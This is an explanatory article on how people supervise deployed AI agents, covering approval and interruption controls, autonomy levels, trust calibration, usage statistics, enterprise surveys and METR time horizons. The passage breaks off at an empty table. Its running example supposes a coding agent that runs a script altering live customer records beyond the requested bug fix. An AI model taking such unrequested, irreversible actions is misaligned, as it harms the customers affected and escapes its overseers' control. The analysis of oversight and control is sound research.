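# Human supervision, intervention and trust in deployed AI agents

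## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent, and what is disputed?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, taking actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, an agent can edit files, run programs, fill in web forms or spend money from an account, and it may do much of this before anyone checks. Companies now use agents to write software, operate ordinary computer programs and take actions in people's accounts.

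Supervising an agent means monitoring, checking, steering, stopping or overriding it. Many authors call this oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Intervention is the part of supervision in which a person stops, redirects or takes over from an agent while it is working. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, and agent developers tell users to review what their agents do. People disagree about whether users can do this well and how long anyone will need to do it.

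### The loop

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell coding agents, describe how their products work in nearly the same terms. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives OpenAI's account. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats, and control returns to the user only when the model produces a message instead of a tool request. A single turn, from the user's request to that message, can include hundreds of tool calls.

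A developer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to fix a bug that sends invoices to customers' old addresses after they move. The agent would probably follow the sequence in *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent: run the tests to see what fails, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. It uses each result to choose its next action.

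So far the agent has touched only files on the developer's machine. But the bug has also left several thousand wrong addresses in the database, and fixing the code does not correct them. The agent may write a short script to correct the addresses and run it on the live customer records. Running the script is one more tool call in the agent's loop, with the same form as the call that opened a file a minute earlier.

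*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) divides an agent into four parts. The model chooses the next step. The harness contains the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Tools are the services the model can use, which in the shop are a command line and a database client. The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there, which might or might not include the password to the shop's live database. Anthropic treats each part as both a source of capability and a place to exercise control, and much of the argument about supervision is over which part deserves the effort.

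### Where a person can act

The developer's first chance to control the agent comes before the work starts, when she sets the goal and the permissions. An instruction such as "Do not touch live data" is text that the model may or may not follow. When a long session fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the software replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. The harness, by contrast, enforces a permission rule whatever the model proposes. But permissions also have gaps. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's agent, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the command-line tool that OpenAI supplies. Tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so a developer who thinks she has blocked the agent from customer data could be wrong if the database connection came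 with a separate add-on.

She can also ask to see a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes what it will do before it edits any source file. If the plan includes "correct existing customer records", the developer can strike it out. But the plan will not include the wrong addresses if the agent has not yet found them. If she approves each action individually, she will see the script just before it runs, but she will have to answer many more requests. Nearly all of them will concern harmless actions, and people's attention to such requests tends to decline, which researchers call approval fatigue. Many products therefore offer some form of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. In Claude Code's version, a classifier automatically checks most actions and blocks those it rates as risky.

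While the agent works, the developer can watch its trace, the record of its reasoning, actions and results. She can also interrupt it. In Claude Code, the escape key cancels the running tool call at once, but a typed correction waits until the current tool calls have finished. If the address script is already running, a typed "stop, not the live database" may reach the model after the script has changed every record.

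Once the agent reports that it is done, the developer can check the result by reading the changed code, running the tests herself or looking at a few invoices. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so she can restore an earlier version of the code with a couple of keystrokes. The snapshots do not cover databases, outside services or software the agent has deployed. If the script damaged the addresses, the shop can recover them only if someone kept a backup, and an invoice already sent to a stranger cannot be recalled even then. Reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo an action's effects after the agent has carried it out, therefore varies from one action to the next within a single job.

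### In the loop, on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve or contribute something before the agent continues, and "on the loop" when the agent proceeds alone while a person watches and may step in. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists both as ways to achieve oversight, along with "human in command", where people decide at a high level how the system functions. In the shop, that would include deciding whether agents may work on customer systems at all. The developer can switch between the first two arrangements mid-job by changing one setting.

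The phrase "human in the loop" can cover arrangements in which the person has little influence. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to distinguish these arrangements precisely. They model the machine as a program that can send questions to a person. A question counts as real only if the answer can affect which outputs remain possible, and the power to halt everything does not count. They call the arrangement trivial monitoring if no question is real, an endpoint action if the program sends one real question at the end and the answer becomes the output, and an involved interaction if it sends real questions repeatedly during the work. In their example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or refuse (trivial monitoring), offer several to choose from (endpoint action),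 or settle the departure time, stops and type of road with the driver along the way (involved interaction).

Under this scheme, an approval box for the address script is trivial monitoring if answering "no" only ends the job, no matter how often such boxes appear. Chiodo and colleagues would class it with the human on the loop, even though the agent waits for an answer. If the developer can also reply "run it on a copy first", the box is no longer trivial monitoring. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how much control a person has.

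### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, which ranks agents by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The table shows the same roles for the invoice bug.

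| Level and user's role | What the user does | The invoice bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The developer hunts for the bug, and the agent summarises files and suggests lines of code |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any time | The agent edits the invoice code while the developer examines the database |
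| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; the agent plans and carries out the work | The agent asks whether old records need correcting too, and the developer answers by message |
| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent works alone until it needs a password or permission to run the script |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent repairs code and records by itself, and the developer can only let it run or shut it down |

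Users have fewer ways to control the agent as its level of autonomy rises. A collaborator can edit the agent's work directly, a consultant may have to ask for changes, and an observer cannot redirect the agent at all. Feng and colleagues recommend low autonomy for high-stakes expert work and doubt that the benefits of level 5 outweigh its risks in most cases. They make an exception for material so complex that a person's involvement would add errors.

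Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable model to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision and still have little agency. Taking away the database password limits what the shop's agent can do, but doesn't change how often it asks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes agents by how much work they do between points of human involvement, which depends on how they are set up.

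### Trust and reliance, capability and reliability

The right amount of supervision depends on how the agent performs and on how people believe it performs. Trust is the belief that an agent will do what is needed. Reliance is acting as if that were true, by not checking. The distinction matters because an observer sees only the behaviour. A developer with a release due in an hour may accept the agent's changes unread despite doubting them. Where review is mandatory, a colleague may read every line of work she fully trusts. Usage records showing that people check less are therefore not enough, alone, to establish that they trust the agent more.

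Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the agent performs on the task in question. Wang and colleagues summarise an older literature on automation that describes two ways reliance goes wrong, which are misuse, where people rely on a system that does not merit it, and disuse, where they fail to use a good one. Trust has to be calibrated for each task because an agent that repairs invoice code well might be poor at judging which of a customer's two addresses is current, and a developer who has watched it repair code has learned little about how well it judges addresses.

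Capability is whether an agent can succeed at a task, and developers usually measure it by average success on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability more broadly, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide it into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs under identical conditions turn out the same. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails or someone words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how severe the consequences are when the agent fails.

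Their measure of consistency in outcomes shows what an average conceals. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average this over all tasks. Imagine two agents that both succeed 80% of the time over a hundred tasks. One always succeeds on eighty of them and always fails on the other twenty, so every task contributes 1 and its consistency is 1. The other succeeds eight times in ten on every task and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A benchmark of average success rates them equal. A supervisor can learn which twenty tasks to withhold from the first agent, whereas with the second she has to check everything. (An agent that always failed would also score 1, so the measure is no substitute for capability.)

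Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score. They calculate safety as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. An agent that wiped a customer table in one task out of a hundred, with severity at the maximum of 1, would still score 0.99. Averaging that score with the others would hide the result the shop cares about most, so they treat safety as a separate, hard constraint.

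### Three claims about what will fix the problems

Much of the dispute is about whether better models will remove most of the problems, whether better tools around the model will, and whether the remaining problems depend on people and organisations. A fair test of any of these claims changes only the model, the tools, or the people and organisations, and keeps the other two constant.

To test the better-models claim, one would put a newer model into the same harness, with the same permissions and staff. The claim gains support if harmful actions per task fall, including severe ones, and the agent needs less help. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the help needed as the least user involvement with which an agent reaches a set success rate. Better models could also take over some of the supervisor's work, and Anthropic trains its models to pause and ask in ambiguous situations. Evidence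 against the claim would be success rates that rise while consistency and severity stay the same, errors that become rarer but harder to notice, or failures that persist because the request itself was wrong. Rates per task can also mislead, because if errors per task fall to a tenth and people delegate ten times as many tasks, the total number of errors stays the same.

Mitchell and colleagues reject a strong form of this claim, that vigilant oversight becomes obsolete as developers align AI systems more closely with what people want. They argue that it assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that systems flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. The second objection seems more durable, since a new model could provide the missing advances.

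The better-tools claim concerns the harness, meaning everything around the model: permission systems, sandboxes, snapshots, clearer traces, and automated reviewers that screen each action. A test would keep the model fixed and change the harness. The claim is supported if the agent stays useful and either fewer harmful actions get through or people find more mistakes in the same time. It is weakened if the safeguards block so much harmless work that people switch them off, if richer traces don't help anyone catch errors, or if the damage comes from actions that every rule allowed. The claim partly overlaps with the better-models claim because automated reviewers are often language models, and better models can make them better reviewers.

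Mitchell and colleagues say better tooling is necessary but not enough. They argue that explanations help only people who have the attention and skill to use them, and that no interface can give a reviewer knowledge she lacks. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024) for effective oversight: the overseer understands the system, has the self-control to act on her own judgment, has the power to intervene, and intends what the oversight is for. The shop could fail all four even with an excellent model and excellent tools. Its reviewer might not know the billing code, might be too tired to object, might lack the authority to delay a release, or might earn a bonus for each ticket she closes.

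Evidence for this claim would be that teams using the same agent and tools get different results depending on their training, workload or authority. Evidence against it would be that results hardly vary with who supervises, or that human review does not improve on the agent's own work. Unlike the other two claims, this one is weakened by the word "remaining", because anyone can call any problem that models and tools have not yet fixed a human problem, and then no evidence could count against the claim. To be testable, it has to name particular problems in advance and predict that they will remain after the next improvements in models and tools.

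All three claims can be true. Suppose the script does wipe the shop's address table. A better model might not have run it, a permission rule could have blocked it, and a reviewer with enough time and authority might have refused it. Showing that one of these would have prevented the loss doesn't refute the other two. Anthropic makes a related point about its four parts, that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. The claims conflict when someone says that one remedy will make the others unnecessary, or when an organisation has to choose which to fund first. Policymakers have so far avoided choosing. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (2026), in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, announced guidance that recommends both technical and non-technical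 measures, which is compatible with almost any division of the work between them.

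## How much freedom do people give agents, and is their trust warranted?

Researchers can study how much freedom people give agents by examining logs of what agents and users did, or by asking the people who build and buy agents. Anthropic has some of the most detailed logs, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own products. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot link one call to the next, so it could not reconstruct whole jobs.

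To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves. Claude judged, for instance, how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked these judgments against internal data and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. The shares for human involvement are therefore upper bounds.

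### Longer turns, more auto-approval, more interruptions

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so the increase applies to a very small part of how people use the product. The longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

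By default, Claude Code users must approve each action the agent takes. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

People who auto-approve more actions can also interrupt their agents more, because interrupting partly replaces refusing. A user who approves each action can stop a bad command by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. With auto-approve on, the online shop's developer gets no request to refuse, so if she sees her agent about to access the customer database, she has to interrupt it. Switching to auto-approve therefore turns some refusals into interruptions, even if people object as often as before.

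A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Suppose experience changes only how often users choose auto-approve, not how often they interrupt under each setting. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns while auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% on auto-approve. The calculation is only indicative because it mixes turns with sessions, but a gap that large seems unlikely, though possible. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, or may take on harder tasks that need more of their input.

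Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but users interrupt for mixed reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Somebody who stops a slow agent isn't necessarily checking its work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they watched those turns closely and found nothing wrong, or weren't watching at all.

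The rise in auto-approval may not come from growing trust either. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Most people who distrusted the agent would have stopped using it long before reaching that point. Some of those who stayed may have switched to auto-approval because they never liked the default.

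Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, with Claude rating both difficulty and success. The fall in staff interventions is compatible with the rise in customer interruptions because Anthropic tracked staff interventions per session over those months, but customer interruptions per turn as each user gained experience.

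In the API sample, people were less involved in harder tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls had some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, but the share of jobs that include such an action is higher. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have a better than even chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many jobs will contain none and some will contain several.

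### Could models handle more freedom than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It bases this partly on the smooth growth of the longest turns. If autonomy depended only on the model's capability, turns should have lengthened abruptly with each new release, and they did not. This is decent evidence that something besides the model was changing, perhaps users' confidence or the ambition of their tasks, but weaker evidence that the models had unused capacity. Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, in which case even a sudden gain in capability would appear in the logs as a gradual rise.

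Anthropic also compares its logs with an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable. A model may work much faster than a person, so it could finish a five-hour task within a 42-minute turn. A 50% chance of success is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. The shop's developer would want to know how long a task can be before the agent fails more than, for example, 1% of the time, and that limit would be much shorter than five hours.

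Short turns don't necessarily mean that people are limiting the agent's freedom. Some requests only take the agent a minute, such as a developer's question about which file sends the invoices.

The staff figures can also be read differently. If the models and the product improved between August and December, staff may have given the agents more freedom only in proportion to that improvement, which would mean there was no overhang. To show an overhang, Anthropic would need cases in which people intervened but the agent would have managed without them.

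The claim also depends on whether "handling" autonomy means succeeding on average or consistently. Princeton researchers studying agent reliability report that calibration and safety have improved noticeably, but consistency has improved little. Agents may therefore be able to handle less freedom than their rising success rates suggest.

A direct test of whether this trust is warranted would randomly assign comparable tasks to manual approval or auto-approve, use the same model for both, and measure damage as well as finished work. Users in Anthropic's data chose their own settings, and presumably chose auto-approve more often when they expected no trouble. Later logs will be harder to interpret because Claude Code's automated approval may check each action even in sessions without human approvals. Anthropic's follow-up study, which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, instead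 examines whether people without coding experience can direct an agent.

Anthropic concludes from its findings that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The logs partly support this, since people who use the agent a lot tend to stop approving each action when they can. But approval and interruption rates can't show whether those people are less safe afterwards. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample, and Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to law, medicine or finance, since people can test software before they release it, while checking a legal argument may take as much expertise as writing one.

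### How many steps deployed agents take

Teams that build agents for companies often give them little autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 such teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or in a pilot. Sixty of these respondents reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. For 68% of them it was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five.

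The interviews help explain the limits. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some discretion within each task but none over the order of tasks. Another may only read from live systems, and writes bug reports for engineers to act on. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. Teams said they limited steps because the problems were complex and the agent's plans varied from run to run, which are reasons of trust, and also because long runs were slow.

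Teams also found that a newer model could break a working setup, so some kept an old model running beside the new one. This is some evidence against the claim that better models will fix the problems, at least for companies that have built their prompts and tests around one model's behavior.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest much more caution than Anthropic's, but the two studies use different units. Pan and colleagues count each system once, however many users it has, while Anthropic counts turns and tool calls, which gives the heaviest users the most weight. A 45-second turn probably contains only a handful of tool calls, so the typical Claude Code turn would also fall within ten steps. The difference lies mostly in the longest turns, which a company's fixed workflow would usually rule out.

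The 68% is based on 60 answers, so its margin of error would be about 12 percentage points even if the sample were random. It was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks. They ask readers not to treat their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all since superseded. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may nevertheless last as a deliberate design principle. Their interviews show that teams chose it deliberately in 2025, but not that teams will keep choosing it.

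### Company surveys that point in opposite directions

Surveys of companies are more recent, and they disagree. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, has asked its readers and panel members whether their organisations would let an agent release a change to live systems if it passed automated tests, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation allowed this for certain changes or was working towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

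The 56% combines respondents who already allowed such releases, for specific low-risk agents or changes (32%), with those who were building towards them (24%). It excludes the 16% of the August sample whose organisations had no autonomous agents. Counting all 140 respondents, the share is 47%. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports 66% for the June wave, apparently of all 157 respondents, so the comparable August figure is 47%. The apparent rise from 66% in June to 75% in July may come entirely from the change of denominator.

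August's respondents were a different group from July's. More of them had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but this probably doesn't explain the drop. In July, 88% of these decision-makers were willing to go without review, a higher share than among other respondents, so having more of them in the sample should have raised the overall figure. In August, only 61% of them were willing. Both groups volunteered, however, and could have differed in ways that VentureBeat did not record. A difference in who answered is hard to dismiss, because a 19-point change of policy within one month would be remarkably fast for large companies.

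JumpCloud, which sells software for managing who and what can access a company's systems, reports the reverse trend. According to its July press release, *New Study* (2026), the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11% to 26%. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, a post on JumpCloud's blog, defines high-risk actions as those inside critical databases, live systems and communication platforms, and reports that the most common arrangement, at 44%, is automated review after the action. JumpCloud's headline claim that most organisations have "abandoned" human oversight overstates its findings, because at most 40% required prior human review six months earlier.

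Both trends could be real. JumpCloud's comparison ends by July 2026 and VentureBeat's fall comes after that, so companies could have loosened their controls for months and then tightened them. The two firms also asked different questions. VentureBeat asked about releasing changes, often low-risk ones, and included companies' plans, while JumpCloud asked about current rules for high-risk actions. A company that lets an agent release a new button colour unchecked, but requires human approval before it accesses or changes customer records, would count towards both VentureBeat's 56% and JumpCloud's 25%.

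It is also unclear whether JumpCloud's two waves are comparable. JumpCloud's earlier report, *The Dual Disconnect* (2026), describes a September 2025 survey of 825 IT leaders at American and British organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. The July press release on the second wave gives neither a sample size nor a method. It reports that the share of IT leaders who call their organisation mature in its use of AI fell from 40% to 23%. JumpCloud treats the fall as a more sober self-assessment, but the second wave might equally have reached less advanced organisations.

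Survey answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (August 2026) reports a survey of 200 senior leaders at large firms in the United States and Canada. Caylent, which builds and runs such systems for clients, asked the leaders whether there were conditions under which they would let agents change live systems autonomously, and 98% said yes. In the same month, 42% of VentureBeat's respondents with agents expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. Someone could honestly give both answers if they didn't expect their conditions to be met soon.

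In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers surveyed say their AI can act on its own. In *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, Salivio (2026) reports a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which found that most organisations still limit their agents' autonomy. These findings are compatible because an agent can act on its own within limits.

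The vendors emphasise findings that suit their business. JumpCloud, which sells controls, warns that controls are missing, while Caylent, which sells autonomous operations, finds that nearly everyone is open to them. This doesn't make the numbers false, but vendors choose which questions to ask and which answers to headline. Together, the surveys support only the loose conclusion that by 2026 a substantial minority of companies let agents take some consequential actions without prior human review. They don't show whether that minority is growing.

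### When trust is warranted

The surveys also don't show whether the companies that dropped human review had good reason to trust their agents. Research on older automation, such as autopilots and plant controls, offers ways to judge that. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use the word "trust" only for situations where a person faces uncertainty and vulnerability. They also point out that reliance depends on people's confidence in their own ability, so a developer who doubts the agent may still rely on it for a programming language she barely knows.

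Miscalibrated trust can be too high (overtrust) or too low (undertrust). Lee and See add that trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Suppose the shop's agent gets 99% of code repairs right but only 60% of its decisions about which customer address is current. A developer who expects it to be right about 80% of the time at everything will check too much code and too few addresses. Her trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of performance. They also consider how specific trust is to particular functions and moments. Someone whose trust is specific in time would be more careful for a while after the vendor replaced the model.

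Besides misuse and disuse, *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes abuse, in which designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. This failure doesn't depend on the user's trust. If the shop's management turned on auto-approve for every developer to meet a deadline, the developers would immediately rely on the agent more, even though their opinion of it hadn't changed.

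Even someone whose trust in an agent is perfectly calibrated needs to consider how serious a mistake would be when deciding how much to check. Say the developer correctly believes that the agent errs in 1% of cases, that reading its work takes five minutes, and that she would catch half of the errors. If an error takes an hour to repair, checking saves 0.3 minutes of repair work on average, which is less than the five minutes spent reading. If an error takes 20 hours to repair, checking saves six minutes and is just worth it. So a rise in auto-approval could be sensible even with no change in trust, provided that people use it for work they can easily undo.

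Most of the data above measure reliance, and some measure neither trust nor reliance cleanly.

| Measure | What it records | Trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on auto-approve (Anthropic) | Users letting actions run without approving them | Reliance at that moment; they may check later |
| Interruptions per turn (Anthropic) | Users stopping the agent for any reason | Neither, without the reason |
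| Steps before a person acts (Pan and colleagues) | How developers built the system | Reliance; the interviews add some evidence about trust |
| Releases without human review (Plumb) | Company policy and plans | Reliance, mixed with intention |
| Review before high-risk actions (JumpCloud) | Company rules | Reliance |
| Full trust in automated tests (VentureBeat) | Stated belief | Trust, but in the tests and not in the agent |

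Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services that asked 603 leaders about trust in agents. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored it. In the survey, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) covers a report by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. In that report, people verified more than two thirds of agents' decisions. This figure measures reliance, and it is a share of decisions, so it can't be compared with the share of companies that require review.

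None of these sources compares people's trust in an agent with its performance on the same tasks, so none can test whether that trust is well calibrated. VentureBeat's June survey wave comes closest. Only 5% of respondents said they fully trusted automated evaluation, and half had released an AI feature that passed its tests and then failed a customer, but 66% allowed or planned releases based on such tests. Respondents seem to rely on automated evaluation more than they trust it. That could be reckless, though "fully" sets a high bar, and the releases already allowed were for low-risk agents, where an occasional failure may be acceptable.

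### Trust after an error

Experiments with older automation that Lee and See review suggest that people trust a system less after seeing it fail, then gradually regain trust as it works again. A small fault with unpredictable effects could damage trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because operators can learn to compensate for a constant error. People will therefore probably trust an inconsistent agent less than one with a known weakness, which seems reasonable.

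People can also overreact to mistakes. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had participants look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it. An agent that plausibly explains its own mistake might also increase its user's trust and reliance, whether or not it has become less likely to make another.

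All this applies only to errors that people notice. If an agent's mistakes are rare or hard to see, users can come to trust it more even though it hasn't improved. VentureBeat's July survey of 108 companies may show this. According to a summary by Renascence, a consultancy, trust in automated evaluation rose from 5% to 13% in a month, while the share of companies where a tested feature had later failed customers barely changed, from 50% to 49%. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes the rise mainly to companies that had not yet had such a failure.

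Companies that had been through a failure were moving faster than the others to take people out of release decisions, which one would not expect from the laboratory studies. One possible reason is that companies with many agents have both more failures and more releases than their staff can review. Another is that the failures got past human reviewers too, and managers concluded that the reviewers added little. About half of 108 companies is also a small sample to generalise from. To find out whether failures change what companies do, VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies before and after a failure.

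## How far do better models reduce the need for supervision?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes deserves more trust and needs less checking, so better models should reduce the need for supervision. METR has the best-known measure of how quickly models are improving. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and ran models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

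The paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, although in March METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what the existing tasks can measure. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

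### From half the time to nearly always

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR calculates both horizons by running each model about eight times on each task, then fitting a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The curve falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a higher chance of success requires shorter tasks.

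On a curve of this kind, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is two, so that the odds of failure are proportional to the length of the task. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have these limits:

| Required success rate | Odds of failure | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1 to 4 | 4 hours |
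| 90% | 1 to 9 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 1 to 99 | just under 10 minutes |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed factor. If each doubling of task length tripled the odds of failure, the 99% horizon would be about 53 minutes. If each doubling raised the odds by half, the 99% horizon would be about 22 seconds.

Even so, the table supports a strong argument that much of today's supervision is temporary and that it makes sense to wait for better models. If the curve shifts towards longer tasks without changing shape, every row doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. Getting the 99% horizon from ten minutes to an eight-hour working day would take between five and six doublings, or a little under two years at four months per doubling and a little over three years at seven. People who only want help with tasks of today's length would benefit sooner, because under the same assumption each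 doubling also halves the odds of failure on a task of fixed length. After five doublings, an agent that now fails on one invoice repair in ten would fail on about one in 290.

The argument assumes that the shape of the curve stays the same, which is hard to check at high success rates, where it matters most. METR's suite of more than a hundred tasks is large enough to locate the point where a model succeeds half the time. Telling a 98% success rate from a 99.9% one requires many more attempts, and a single badly specified task could account for all the observed failures. The 99% horizon is therefore mostly an extrapolation. All failures also count equally in the horizon, so a script that crashes harmlessly lowers a model's score as much as one that wipes a database table.

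METR's tasks come from software engineering and research, and models' abilities vary greatly between types of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, but with less robust data for many of them. The general pattern also seems to hold in real use, where Anthropic's economic research found that Claude's success rate falls as the time a person would need for the task rises.

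### How errors add up, and how repairs help

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are so much harder to complete than short ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of cases, or 37%. Agents can also notice and repair their own errors. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors the agent repairs and *n* the number of steps, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired error is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, this gives:

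| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
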